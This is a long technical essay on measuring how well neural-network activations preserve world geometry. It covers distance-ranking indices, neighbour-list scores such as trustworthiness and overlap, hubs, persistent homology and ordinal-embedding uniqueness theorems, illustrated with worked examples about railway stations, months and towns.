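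For unrelated layouts without ties, both indices have an expected value of one half. Soares and colleagues prove this by noting that if B and C are random draws, swapping their labels changes nothing, so "B is nearer" and "C is nearer" each have probability ½ in each layout. The two layouts therefore agree with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, for any number of items and dimensions. The chance level of centred kernel alignment, a popular score for comparing networks, varies with the numbers of points and dimensions. In tests on independent random points, it ranged over almost the whole scale, and in some settings it was close to a perfect match.

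A score should therefore be judged by how far it exceeds ½. Soares and colleagues correctly explain that 0.57 would mean that 57% of the comparisons agree. But if there are no ties, the index is the Kendall rank correlation rescaled from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, so 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14.

Ties change the baseline. If a share p of the comparisons are tied in one layout and a share q in the other, the expected score for unrelated layouts is

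pq + ½(1 − p)(1 − q).

The treatment of ties matters for game boards and street grids, where many distances are exactly equal. On the eight-station line, 12 of the 168 triplet comparisons are ties, as are 44 of the 210 quadruplet comparisons. Real activations almost never tie. If ties must be matched exactly, a network with a perfect ranking and a trace of noise would be wrong on every tied comparison, and could score no more than 0.93 on triplets and 0.79 on quadruplets. Chance levels would be 0.46 and 0.40. The simplest remedy is to leave out comparisons between equal world distances, since ordinal preservation requires nothing of them.

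**Outliers.** A few badly misplaced items can affect only the comparisons that include them. If 2% of 1,000 items move, however far, 94.1% of triplets and 92.2% of quadruplets contain none of them, so the indices can change by at most 0.059 and 0.078. When Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of a set of random points by increasing amounts, the triplet index stayed near 0.94, while centred kernel alignment fell almost to zero. On a map of 40,000 places, one misplaced village can alter at most 3 in every 40,000 triplets, but it can ruin a distortion score by itself. For the same reason, a triplet score very close to 1 doesn't guarantee that any particular village is well placed.

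The 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset form about 31 trillion triplets, but the index can be estimated from a random sample. A sample of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) triplets is enough to estimate it to within ε with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 and a probability of 95%, that is 18,445 triplets, regardless of the number of items.

### What a perfect triplet score implies about neighbours

Soares and colleagues also prove that, when there are no ties, the triplet index is 1 exactly when the two layouts agree on every item's k nearest neighbours for every k. An index of 1 implies this agreement because it means that every comparison from, say, Paris has the same answer in both layouts. The other cities are then in the same order of distance from Paris, so its k nearest neighbours are the same for every k.

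Conversely, suppose the lists agree at every size. Paris's fifth-nearest city is the one in its list of five but not in its list of four. Each list is the same in both layouts, so the fifth-nearest city is the same too. Repeating this for every position recovers the whole order. The lists only need to go up to size N − 2, where N is the number of items, because the one item still missing must come last.

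Agreement between neighbour lists of a single size is a much weaker requirement. Soares and colleagues describe three tight, widely separated clusters, the third of which moves as a block from beside the first to beside the second. If each cluster has k items, every item keeps the same k − 1 nearest neighbours, so the neighbour lists of that size match perfectly. But the triplet index falls below 1, because items in the first cluster are now nearest to a different cluster.

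The equivalence holds only for perfect scores. For imperfect ones, the triplet index cannot exceed a weighted average of the neighbour agreement at each neighbourhood size k, with weights proportional to k. Large neighbourhoods therefore dominate the average. With 40,000 items, all sizes up to 10 together have less than a ten-millionth of the weight. If noise scrambled the order of every item's 100 nearest neighbours and changed nothing else, it could affect only about six triplets in a million. A triplet index of 0.99 for a world map is therefore good evidence that the continents are in the right places, but almost no evidence that the streets within a city are.

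### Why a network might keep the ranking but not the distances

There is a theory of how training on text could produce layout B. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues start with word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers, one for each word, that an algorithm learns from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them together and P_i P_j the probability if words paired up at random. The theory uses the normalised difference

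M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The entry M_ij is 0 if words i and j occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and never more than 2. It is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), a standard measure of association. Earlier work showed that algorithms such as word2vec approximately learn embeddings whose inner products (found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results) reproduce M. The match is exact if the embeddings have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues.

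The central assumption is that the association M_ij between two words that name places or times depends only on the distance r between those places or times. This symmetry means that M_ij = C(r) for a single function C. April and June, for example, have the same association as September and November.

The distances follow in one step. The squared distance between two embeddings is the inner product of each with itself, added together, minus twice their inner product with each other:

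squared distance = C(0) + C(0) − 2C(r) = 2(C(0) − C(r)).

If C falls as r grows, so that nearer places co-occur more, the distance between embeddings increases with r. Because the same C applies to every pair, the embeddings then preserve the ranking of distances in its stronger form. The derivation does not imply that embedding distance is proportional to r. That would require C to fall by an amount proportional to r², and there is no evident reason why co-occurrence in text would do so.

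It also works on a loop, where C falls as two items get farther apart, until they are on opposite sides. No layout of the months can make the straight-line distances between them match their distances round the year, but a circle preserves the ranking of those distances.

For months and years, Karkada and colleagues find that C is close to an exponential, e^(−r/σ), where σ sets how quickly the association fades. Activation distance is then

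√(2(1 − e^(−r/σ))),

which is layout B, with σ equal to 2 kilometres. When r is much smaller than σ, this is approximately √(2r/σ), so places four times as far apart have embeddings only twice as far apart. At three times σ the distance is already 1.38, so every longer one has to fit between that and the limit of 1.41, where a little noise can scramble the ranking.

A coordinate probe can still do very well on such a layout. Karkada and colleagues show that the principal components of the embeddings are waves, and that the slowest waves are the strongest when C is exponential. A weighted sum of these waves can approximate a straight scale. For many evenly spaced items on a loop, their bound implies that the best linear probe on the first 21 components explains at least 94% of the variance (R² ≥ 0.94).

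### The conflict with the path-length theorem

As layout B showed, similarity that falls exponentially is too steep at close range for the path-length theorem in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* to apply. The path then gets longer as items are added, at a rate given by the square-root law. If n equal steps cover a distance r, each step is about √(2r/(nσ)) long and the whole path is about √(2rn/σ), so using four times as many steps doubles the path's length.

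A vocabulary is finite, so a path through twelve months or a hundred years has finite length. If the items are evenly spaced, the steps between them are equal, and path length is still proportional to time. With unevenly spaced items, path length would not be proportional to distance. Two cities with many towns between them would be farther apart along the path than two cities the same distance apart with a desert between them.

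The two theories may conflict less than they seem to. The curve's length grows without limit because of the fastest waves, which are weak but oscillate so quickly that each adds about as much to the squared speed along the curve as a slow wave does. Without them, the curve is smooth and has finite length. Modell and colleagues measured path lengths for colours and dates after projecting onto a few principal components, which removes much of this fine structure. Path lengths could therefore match in the projection even if the full embeddings followed the square-root law.

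Projection can damage the ranking, though. In layout B, stations 1 and 8 are 1.39 apart and stations 2 and 7 are 1.35 apart, which is the correct order. If we keep only the two strongest principal components, the distances become 1.12 and 1.21, which reverses the order. The line then looks like a horseshoe with its ends turned in, as in layout C. A fold in a two-dimensional plot is therefore not evidence of a fold in the activations.

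### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence for a vocabulary of 25,000 words in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. For the twelve months, association falls with the interval between them, roughly following an exponential adapted to a loop. The main exception is a month's association with itself, C(0). This deviation adds the same constant to every squared distance, so it doesn't change the ranking. Associations between the years from 1700 to 2020 also fit an exponential, after a constant shift that cancels out of C(0) − C(r).

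The predicted geometry resembles that of embeddings trained on the same text. The months form a loop, the years form an open curve, and pairs of principal components trace the predicted wave patterns. The waves' relative sizes are about right, but their absolute sizes are not. On Wikipedia, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and the embeddings reproduce a version of M with the eigenvalues' negative signs removed. An error in overall scale does not affect a ranking, but a change in the shape of C could. The ranking therefore depends on the altered function also falling, which it roughly does for months and years.

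Some departures have obvious causes. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily. In both cases the symmetry fails because some items differ from the others in more than their position.

Direct co-occurrence is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to its chance value and built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, apart from "May", which was left out of the projection. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more with December, and "beach", which occurs more with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. If every seasonal word becomes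 more common around its own time of year in the same way, the association between any two of them again depends only on how far apart their times of year are. The symmetry can therefore emerge from the vocabulary as a whole.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, months form a circle and years an open curve, and maps of the strongest components for the 48 contiguous US states show the slow variation that the theory predicts. These comparisons mostly show predicted and measured patterns side by side, and they do not establish how much of the ranking survives. Some of the data clearly violate it. The model reads years digit by digit, so similarity rises again between years a century apart, such as 1735 and 1835, when it should keep falling. For the states, Karkada and colleagues left out the strongest component because it separated two-token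 names, such as New York and North Dakota, from one-token names. Straight-line distance between whole activations includes that component, so it places some states apart for reasons unrelated to geography.

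## Preserving neighbourhoods and overall shape

Topological preservation can mean preserving either neighbour lists or continuous shape. For neighbour lists, a researcher chooses a number k and checks whether each item's k nearest items in the world are also its k nearest in the activations. Mathematicians call a change that preserves continuous shape a homeomorphism. According to *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, a homeomorphism preserves connected pieces, holes and branching points, among other things.

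### Why neither standard implies the other

Suppose a network spaces the eight railway stations so that each gap is twice the one before, at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256. The line keeps its continuous shape because it is still unbroken and the stations are still in order. But some neighbourhoods change. Station 4, at position 16, is now closer to every earlier station than to station 5: station 3 is 8 away, station 2 is 12, station 1 is 14 and station 5 is 16. With k = 2, the next station along the line drops out of the nearest-neighbour lists of stations 3 to 7.

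Milder stretching also changes longer lists of nearest neighbours. On an even scale, the ten years nearest to 1990 are the five on each side. On the logarithmic scale that seems to fit GPT-2's years, 1984 is slightly nearer to 1990 than 1995 is, so it takes 1995's place among the ten.

Neighbour lists can also stay the same when the overall shape changes. If four islands surround a circular lagoon and each has three villages, then with k = 2, every village's list contains just the other two villages on its island. A network could move the islands from a ring into a straight row without changing any list.

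Claims about shape also need an assumption that neighbour lists don't. A finite set of separate points has no loops, so the claim that the twelve months form a loop is about a curve on which the points are assumed to lie.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

The usual scores for neighbour lists, trustworthiness and continuity, come from data visualisation. *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity* (Venna and Kaski, 2005) describes two errors that can occur when a program draws high-dimensional data on a flat display. Points that were far apart can become neighbours, which lowers trustworthiness, and points that were neighbours can end up far apart, which lowers continuity. Venna and Kaski compare the trade-off between these scores to the one between precision and recall in a search engine, where returning fewer wrong results often means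 missing more right ones.

To score a network in the same way, we can put the world layout in the place of the original data and the activations in the place of the display. A false neighbour is then an item that is on another item's list in the activations but not in the world. A lost neighbour is on the list in the world but not in the activations. For n items,

trustworthiness = 1 − S × Σ (world rank − k), summed over all false neighbours

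continuity = 1 − S × Σ (activation rank − k), summed over all lost neighbours

where S = 2 ÷ (nk(2n − 3k − 1)).

The nearest item has rank 1, the second nearest has rank 2, and so on. For k below half of n, the factor S makes trustworthiness 0 when every item's k nearest neighbours in the activations are the k items farthest from it in the world. For eight stations and k = 2, the two farthest stations have ranks 6 and 7, so the largest possible penalty is 4 + 5 = 9 per station, or 72 in total.

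In layout C, where the line bends round most of a circle, only the two end stations have a wrong neighbour. Station 1's two nearest stations should be 2 and 3, but in the activations they are 2 and 8. Station 8 is the farthest from station 1 in the world, with rank 7, so it adds a penalty of 5. Station 8 gains station 1 in the same way, which adds another 5, so trustworthiness is 1 − 10/72, or 0.86. Station 1 loses station 3, which ranks third in the activations and adds a penalty of 1. Station 8's lost neighbour also adds 1, so continuity is 1 − 2/72, or 0.97.

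The scores differ because the bend brings distant stations together without pushing nearby ones far apart. Swapping the roles of the world and the activations would swap the two scores, so a researcher has to check which is which. In the standard function, scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.trustworthiness*, the ranks come from the first argument and the neighbour lists from the second. The world layout therefore goes first for trustworthiness and second for continuity. For places on the globe, world distances can be measured either over the surface or straight through the Earth, because both put a city's neighbours in the same order.

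*Mapping without visualizing local default is nonsense* (Lespinats and Aupetit, 2010) calculates both scores separately for each item and colours the map accordingly. In layout C, trustworthiness is 0.44 at each end station and 1 everywhere else. The overall score of 0.86 is the average across all eight stations, so it doesn't show which ones score low.

### Neighbour overlap and the choice of k

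A simpler score is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the average share of each item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both layouts:

overlap = (1/n) × Σ (number of shared neighbours ÷ k).

Two items do not have to be on each other's lists, despite the score's name. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses this score to compare models with each other, after a stricter measure, centred kernel alignment, had shown only a very weak trend. (A related score in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) counts shared links in spanning trees, which join all the items without forming loops.) The same formula can also compare a model with the world.

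In layout C with k = 2, six stations keep both neighbours and two keep one, so the overlap is 7/8. All three scores depend on k:

| k | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With k = 1 the bend has no effect, because each station's nearest neighbour is still an adjacent station. With k = 4 it also affects the stations next to the ends. A score at one convenient k is therefore weak evidence, and researchers should report scores for a range of k values.

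Ties can make a list of nearest neighbours ambiguous, as Soares and colleagues point out. On a chessboard, a square in the middle has four squares at distance 1 and four at distance √2, so it has a clear list of four or eight nearest squares but not of five. In the table, I assume that ties are broken in the same way in both layouts.

The expected overlap for unrelated layouts is k/(n − 1), which is small for large sets. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) gives a chance level of about 0.0031 for 3,277 astronomical objects and k = 10. An overlap of 0.1 would be far above chance, though nine in ten neighbours would be wrong. Chance levels are much higher for trustworthiness and continuity, and Venna and Kaski found that random neighbourhoods score about 0.5 on both.

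Like the triplet index, trustworthiness can stay high despite large errors when there are many items. Suppose that, for each of 40,000 places, the ten nearest in the activations are drawn at random from the thousand nearest in the world. Overlap is only 0.01, but trustworthiness is 0.99, because a false neighbour with rank 500 is still near the top of a list of 40,000.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, applied these scores to networks that learn to predict the next image while moving through simulated environments. They compared the networks' internal states with true positions using two scores: the harmonic mean of trustworthiness and continuity, and the overlap minus its chance level. In an indoor environment, training the network to keep its states consistent with an estimate of its own movement raised the first score by 9.4% and the second by 32.3%.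 The two percentages are hard to compare because only the second score is zero at chance.

Two simpler ways of supplying information about movement also improved the neighbourhood scores, but they did not consistently improve estimates of absolute position, and in some environments they made those estimates worse.

### Folds, tears and misplaced countries

Lespinats and Aupetit use the ordinary flat map of the Earth to illustrate tears. The globe has to be cut somewhere, usually through the Pacific and at the poles, and neighbouring places on either side of a cut end up far apart on the map. People still use the map successfully because they know where the cuts are, but they usually don't know where the cuts are in a flat map of a network's activations.

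A fold, by contrast, creates false neighbours without separating true ones. Viewed edge-on, a sheet folded down the middle looks like a line bent into a hairpin. Suppose a line of 1,000 stations, spaced 1 unit apart, is bent this way so that its two halves lie side by side, 0.1 units apart. With k = 10, about half of each station's neighbours come from the other side of the hairpin. Suppose instead that a network cuts the line in the middle and moves the halves far apart.

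| Change to the line | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Overlap | Continuous shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold into a hairpin | 0.67 | 0.997 | 0.50 | Still one unbroken line |
| Cut in the middle | above 0.9999 | 0.9985 | 0.997 | Two separate pieces |

The fold does not harm the line's overall shape as long as the two sides do not touch, while the cut breaks the line in two. The neighbour scores are almost the opposite, because the fold affects nearly every station and the cut affects only the ten closest to it. Venna and Kaski saw a similar effect in one of their drawing methods, which split a sphere open into roughly two discs when they set it to favour trustworthiness alone.

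Cutting along every border produces an error that matters more for world maps. In a hypothetical world, 100 square countries fit together edge to edge, each with 400 places in a 20-by-20 grid. A network arranges the places correctly within each country but packs each country into a tight cluster and puts the clusters in random positions. With k = 8, a place in the interior of a country keeps all eight of its nearest neighbours. In a country surrounded by others, only 236 of the 3,200 neighbour-list entries are places in other countries, so few can be wrong. Overlap is about 0.93, continuity about 0.97 and trustworthiness above 0.9999, even though the network has no information about which countries border each other.

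If the countries were islands far apart, all three scores would be exactly 1. Larger neighbourhoods can reveal the problem, but k has to be about as large as the number of places in a country. A more direct check is to compare distances between cluster centres, as the Cluster Distance Score described in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) does. Scores of cluster separation, such as the silhouette score, would not help, because the misplaced countries are very well separated.

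### Hubs and uneven sampling

In high-dimensional data, a few points often appear on very many neighbour lists. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, call these points hubs and explain how they can arise. When distances depend on many independent dimensions, they tend to become nearly equal. For random points in 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25 and none are below 20. Being slightly closer to the centre of the data than the rest then makes a point slightly closer to almost every other point, so it becomes a neighbour of many points it has little in common with.

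Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models, using activations for 50,000 text snippets from each of three collections. With k = 10, they counted any item on at least 100 lists as a hub. When they compared snippets by straight-line distance, hubs appeared on the lists of snippets that had quite different meanings.

A flat map cannot contain such hubs. The area around any town can be divided into six wedges of 60 degrees. If more than k towns in one wedge had the central town on their lists, the one farthest from the centre would have at least k towns nearer to it than the central town, so the central town could not be on its list. At most k towns per wedge can therefore list the central town, or 6k in total (ignoring ties). With k = 10, the limit is 60, so if a town's activation is on 100 lists, at least 40 of those entries must be false, and each one takes the place of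 a true neighbour.

Hubs also leave other points on few neighbour lists or none. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) calls these points antihubs and finds that correcting for hubs usually makes neighbours more similar in meaning. But such corrections change the distance measure, so a good score afterwards applies to the corrected distances. The experiments used text snippets and vocabulary items rather than place names, among which hubs may be more or less common.

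Uneven sampling also means that the same k tests fine detail in one region and coarse layout in another. A city's ten nearest neighbours in a dataset may lie within a few streets of one another, while a desert town's ten may be spread over hundreds of kilometres. The average score mostly reflects the regions with the most items. Using all items within a fixed distance would keep the geographic scale constant, but some places would then have no neighbours.

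### Persistent homology: finding loops and holes

Persistent homology is a method for studying continuous shape from scattered points. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, describe it as growing a ball around every point and recording which holes appear and disappear. The version that they and most others use links two points if they are no farther apart than a chosen scale, and fills in a triangle once all three sides are linked. As the scale grows, separate pieces merge, loops form, and triangles eventually fill the loops. Each piece or loop has a bar that runs from the scale where it appears to the scale where it vanishes. Together, the bars are called a barcode, and the long ones are those likely to reflect the underlying shape.

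Suppose the activations for the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. At a scale of zero, there are twelve separate pieces. At 0.52, every month links to the next, so the pieces merge into one and a loop appears. The loop lasts until the scale reaches 1.73, when months four apart become linked and triangles, such as the one joining January, May and September, fill it in. The loop's bar therefore runs from 0.52 to 1.73.

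Layout C also produces a loop, although the railway line has none. Its stations merge into one piece at 0.73, its ends link at 1.00, and triangles fill the resulting loop at 1.80. With only eight stations, the gap between the ends is not much wider than the gaps between adjacent stations, so the barcode can't clearly distinguish an open curve from a closed one. With a station every 100 metres, the line would be one piece at 0.07, and the gap of 1.00 between the ends would be obvious.

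Noise is a serious problem in high dimensions. When Damrich and colleagues placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate, the true loop disappeared among spurious ones. Such noise adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to every squared distance. The bar for the months would then run from about 2.55 to 3.04, less than half its original length, and random variation in the distances could produce other bars of similar length. In a language model, features unrelated to the calendar can have much the same effect.

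Their remedy starts from neighbour lists, which are more robust than distances to this kind of noise. They link nearest neighbours, as in the estimates of path length, but then use a distance that is small when many routes connect two points, so a single false link across the circle does much less harm.

### What a barcode can certify

The best-known success of this method concerns grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of several locations in a repeating hexagonal pattern. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded hundreds of these cells in rats and separately analysed six groups of them, called modules. Theory predicted that each module's activity would lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus should give four long bars: one for its single connected piece, two for its independent loops and one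 for its hollow interior.

After reducing the activity to six dimensions, Gardner and colleagues found these four bars in every module as the rats moved around an open box. All four were longer than any bar in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The torus also persisted on a wheel-shaped track, where the cells' regular firing pattern was distorted. During sleep, it persisted in most modules. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) later found that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in making the torus appear.

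This is strong evidence that the neural activity has the shape of a torus, whereas the box is flat and has edges. Because the firing pattern repeats, several places in the box correspond to the same point on the torus. A single module therefore fails the shape standard as a map of the whole box, even though nearby positions produce similar activity.

Even a clear barcode does not always identify a shape. A hollow ball with two hoops attached would have the same four long bars as a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* sets out conditions under which homology is enough to identify the shape. The surface must be two-dimensional everywhere, have no edges or singular points, and be orientable (which excludes one-sided surfaces such as the Klein bottle). Researchers have to check these conditions separately.

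A barcode also doesn't record which item is at which point. If the names of the months are shuffled around their circle, every bar stays the same, even though the calendar order is lost. To show that the loop represents the year, a researcher must also check that the months are in calendar order around it.

For small sets, a long bar does not establish that the model uses the space between the points. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circular arrangements of weekdays and months in language models. Seven evenly spaced weekdays on a circle of radius 1 would give a long bar, from 0.87 to 1.95, whether or not the model ever uses the arcs between them.

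Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested those stretches, mainly in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an early-layer activation along it at a steady rate. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model were switching between seven states. (The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output.)

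They also looked for inputs that would fall between the days. Adding a time of day to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Activations from nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text also formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

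Each day's two nearest neighbours by angle around the circle are still the days before and after it, so the network meets the neighbour-list standard for k = 2. The evidence that it represents the week as a continuous loop is much weaker.

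## How far distances, rankings and neighbour lists fix a layout

Suppose we have only one record of a map, either its table of distances, the ranking of those distances, or each item's list of neighbours. If every layout that fits the record is a similarity transformation of the original, the record fixes everything except position, orientation and scale, which a few known points can settle. If very different layouts also fit, a network can perfectly meet the standard based on that record and still arrange the items very differently from how they are arranged in the world.

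### Exact distances

Classical scaling turns a complete table of straight-line distances back into coordinates. *Functional Multidimensional Scaling* (2025) dates the method to a 1938 paper by Young and Householder. For example, if four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle that measures 8 kilometres from west to east and 6 from south to north, the method can recover the rectangle's shape and size from the distances between the towns.

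The first step squares every distance. The second, double-centring, subtracts its row and column means from each entry, adds the mean of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −½. Here all these means are 50, so each entry becomes (50 − squared distance) ÷ 2.

| Pair | Distance (km) | Squared | After double-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town and itself | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Ends of a short side | 6 | 36 | 7 |
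| Ends of a long side | 8 | 64 | −7 |
| Opposite corners | 10 | 100 | −25 |

The last column contains the inner products of the towns' positions, measured from the centre of the rectangle. The 25, for instance, is the square of each town's 5-kilometre distance from the centre.

The third step finds the table's eigenvectors. Each is a list of numbers, one per town, and multiplying it by the table only scales it by a constant, called its eigenvalue. One eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½), with eigenvalue 64, and another is (½, −½, ½, −½), with eigenvalue 36. Multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives 4, 4, −4, −4 for the first coordinate and 3, −3, 3, −3 for the second, which puts the towns back at the corners of the rectangle. The other two eigenvalues are 0, so the layout has no third dimension.

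Reversing the signs of an eigenvector gives a mirror image that fits the table of distances equally well. As *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Multidimensional Scaling* (2018) explains, the coordinates are unique only up to rotation and reflection. Classical multidimensional scaling also centres the layout at zero, which is an arbitrary choice. Exact distances therefore fix a layout up to rotation, reflection and shift.

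If a network preserves distances up to a common factor c, classical scaling of its activation distances gives the world layout enlarged or shrunk by c. The number of non-zero eigenvalues stays the same. If a network preserved the distances on a flat map, all its activations would therefore have to lie on a plane, even in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

Some tables do not come from straight-line distances. For the three rail branches that meet at a junction, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and −0.25, and the last would require a coordinate with a negative square, which no real number has. *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (2026) describes the usual response of discarding the negative eigenvalues and accepting an approximation. Here the approximation is the least-distorted layout described earlier, with the junction 1.15 kilometres from each stop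 instead of 1.

### What a ranking leaves open

With few items, a ranking of the distances between them allows many different layouts. Suppose towns A and C are 100 kilometres apart, and town B is closer to A than to C and less than 100 kilometres from both. B could then be anywhere in an area of about 6,100 square kilometres.

Ranking the 28 distances between the eight railway stations also leaves some freedom in where to place them. They could lie on a straight line with gaps that alternate between 1 and 3 units, at positions 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13. Stations one step apart are then 1 or 3 units apart, those two steps apart are always 4, those three steps apart are 5 or 7, and so on. Every distance over more steps is larger than every distance over fewer, and ordinal preservation allows distances that were equal in the original to differ in the layout. This layout therefore preserves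 the ranking perfectly, although its distortion is 3.

The pattern works for any number of stations, but the position errors shrink as stations are added. After the best shift and rescaling, each of the eight stations is about 250 metres from its true place. If the stations were 10 metres apart, each would be off by about 2.5 metres. The distortion would still be 3, because some adjacent stations would still be three times as far apart as others. A ranking of more items fixes positions more accurately, but it doesn't necessarily fix the ratios between the shortest distances.

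### Why the freedom shrinks

Shepard argued in 1966 that if the points fill a continuous region, a map that preserves every ranking must be a similarity transformation. Real data consist of finitely many points, and for these the claim remained a conjecture until Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2014) proved in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* that a complete ranking of distances approximately determines a large finite set of points, up to a similarity transformation.

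Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended the result to weaker rankings that compare only distances sharing an item. If the points fill a bounded, connected, open region of d-dimensional space more and more densely, any d-dimensional layout that respects all the comparisons approaches a similarity transformation of the true layout.

The core of Arias-Castro's proof is elementary geometry and is easiest to follow in the plane. As the points become dense, the layout approaches a continuous map from the region into the plane, and this map must preserve the same comparisons.

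Suppose B and C are equally far from A, and call the three points' images A′, B′ and C′. If we move C slightly away from A, it is farther from A than B is, so C′ must be at least as far from A′ as B′ is. This remains true as the move shrinks to zero, so it holds for C's original position. Swapping B and C gives the opposite inequality, so B′ and C′ are equally far from A′. The map therefore takes isosceles triangles to isosceles triangles, and equilateral triangles to equilateral ones.

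The next step uses two equilateral triangles that lie back to back on a shared edge. Their images are also equilateral triangles with a shared edge. In a plane, the third corner of such a triangle has only two possible positions, one on each side of the shared edge, so the images must also lie back to back unless the whole layout collapses to a point. The midpoint of the two outer corners is equally far from both of them, and equally far from both ends of the shared edge. Its image has the same properties, and the only point in the plane that does is the midpoint of the outer corners' images.

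A continuous map that preserves midpoints also preserves quarters, eighths and every finer division of a line, so it must be affine. It can at most stretch, shear, rotate or shift the layout. Uneven stretching or shearing would make the equal sides of some isosceles triangles unequal, which leaves only similarity transformations. The argument works within small overlapping patches, which must all share the same transformation because the region is connected.

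Arias-Castro also bounds the error in terms of ε, the largest distance from any place in the region to the nearest item. With a complete ranking, the largest error in any item's position is at most a constant times ε. The constant depends on the region and the dimension, and the theorem does not give its value. For 10,000 towns spread evenly over a square 1,000 kilometres wide, ε is about 7 kilometres. With only the weaker form of ranking, the bound is proportional to √ε. In two dimensions, halving the bound then takes 16 times as many towns, rather than 4 times as many with a complete ranking.

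### Recovering distances from neighbour lists

Long enough lists of each item's nearest neighbours can fix the distances between items, even though the lists don't record how far away those neighbours are.

Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola (2014), in *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs*, showed how to recover distances from neighbour lists. They start with a graph that has an arrow from each item to each of its neighbours, and imagine a walker who repeatedly follows a randomly chosen arrow. If items are denser to the east, more of each item's neighbours lie that way, and the walker tends to drift east. How often the walker visits an item therefore indicates how dense its surroundings are.

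In two dimensions, when all lists have the same length, the rate at which the walker visits an item is proportional to the square of the density around it. An item that the walker visits 16 times as often as another lies in a region 4 times as dense, where neighbours are typically half as far away. Adding up these local lengths along routes through the graph gives the distances between items, up to a common scale.

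The proof requires the number of neighbours, k, to grow faster than

n^(2/(d+2)) × (log n)^(d/(d+2)),

where n is the number of items and d is the dimension of the layout, which the researcher has to know. For 10,000 items in two dimensions, this expression is about 300, far above the ten neighbours that researchers often use. For the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, it is about 650. These figures leave out constants, and the condition concerns how k grows with n, so it doesn't show that ten neighbours are too few for a particular set. Hashimoto and colleagues found that their method performed well on simulated data even when k grew only as fast as log n, which is about 9 for 10,000 items.

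Their proof also relies on a smoothness condition on the visit rates. They conjecture that this condition follows from their other assumptions, but do not prove it. Earlier support for recovery from neighbour lists was less secure. Terada and von Luxburg's *Local Ordinal Embedding* states that local ordinal information is enough to reconstruct a layout in the large-sample limit. Arias-Castro points out that their argument for neighbour graphs depends on an "apparently incomplete proof" in a 2013 paper by von Luxburg and Alamgir. His own local theorem needs more information than neighbour lists, because it also requires the ranking of distances among each item's neighbours. In two dimensions, its threshold for k grows at the same rate as that in Hashimoto and colleagues' theorem.

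The method can fail when a neural network's neighbour lists contain hubs. The random walker drifts towards a hub just as it would towards a dense city, so the method would infer that the items around the hub are close together, whether or not they are.

Continuous shape alone doesn't fix any distances. A researcher may know that the activations for a country form one unbroken sheet with no holes, but the sheet for Belgium could be stretched to the size of Russia's and still fit that description.

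### Gaps, small samples and errors

The uniqueness theorems assume that items densely fill a region, but cities are concentrated on continents separated by oceans. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) removes the requirement that the region be connected. The items only need to fill some patch densely, such as part of one continent. The earlier theorem fixes the layout of that patch up to a similarity transformation, and that layout then fixes the positions of the remaining items.

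If a city on a distant island is nearer to Paris than to Berlin, it lies on the Paris side of the line midway between them. A hundred mainland cities give 4,950 such lines, and as more cities fill the mainland, the lines narrow the island city's possible positions to a single point.

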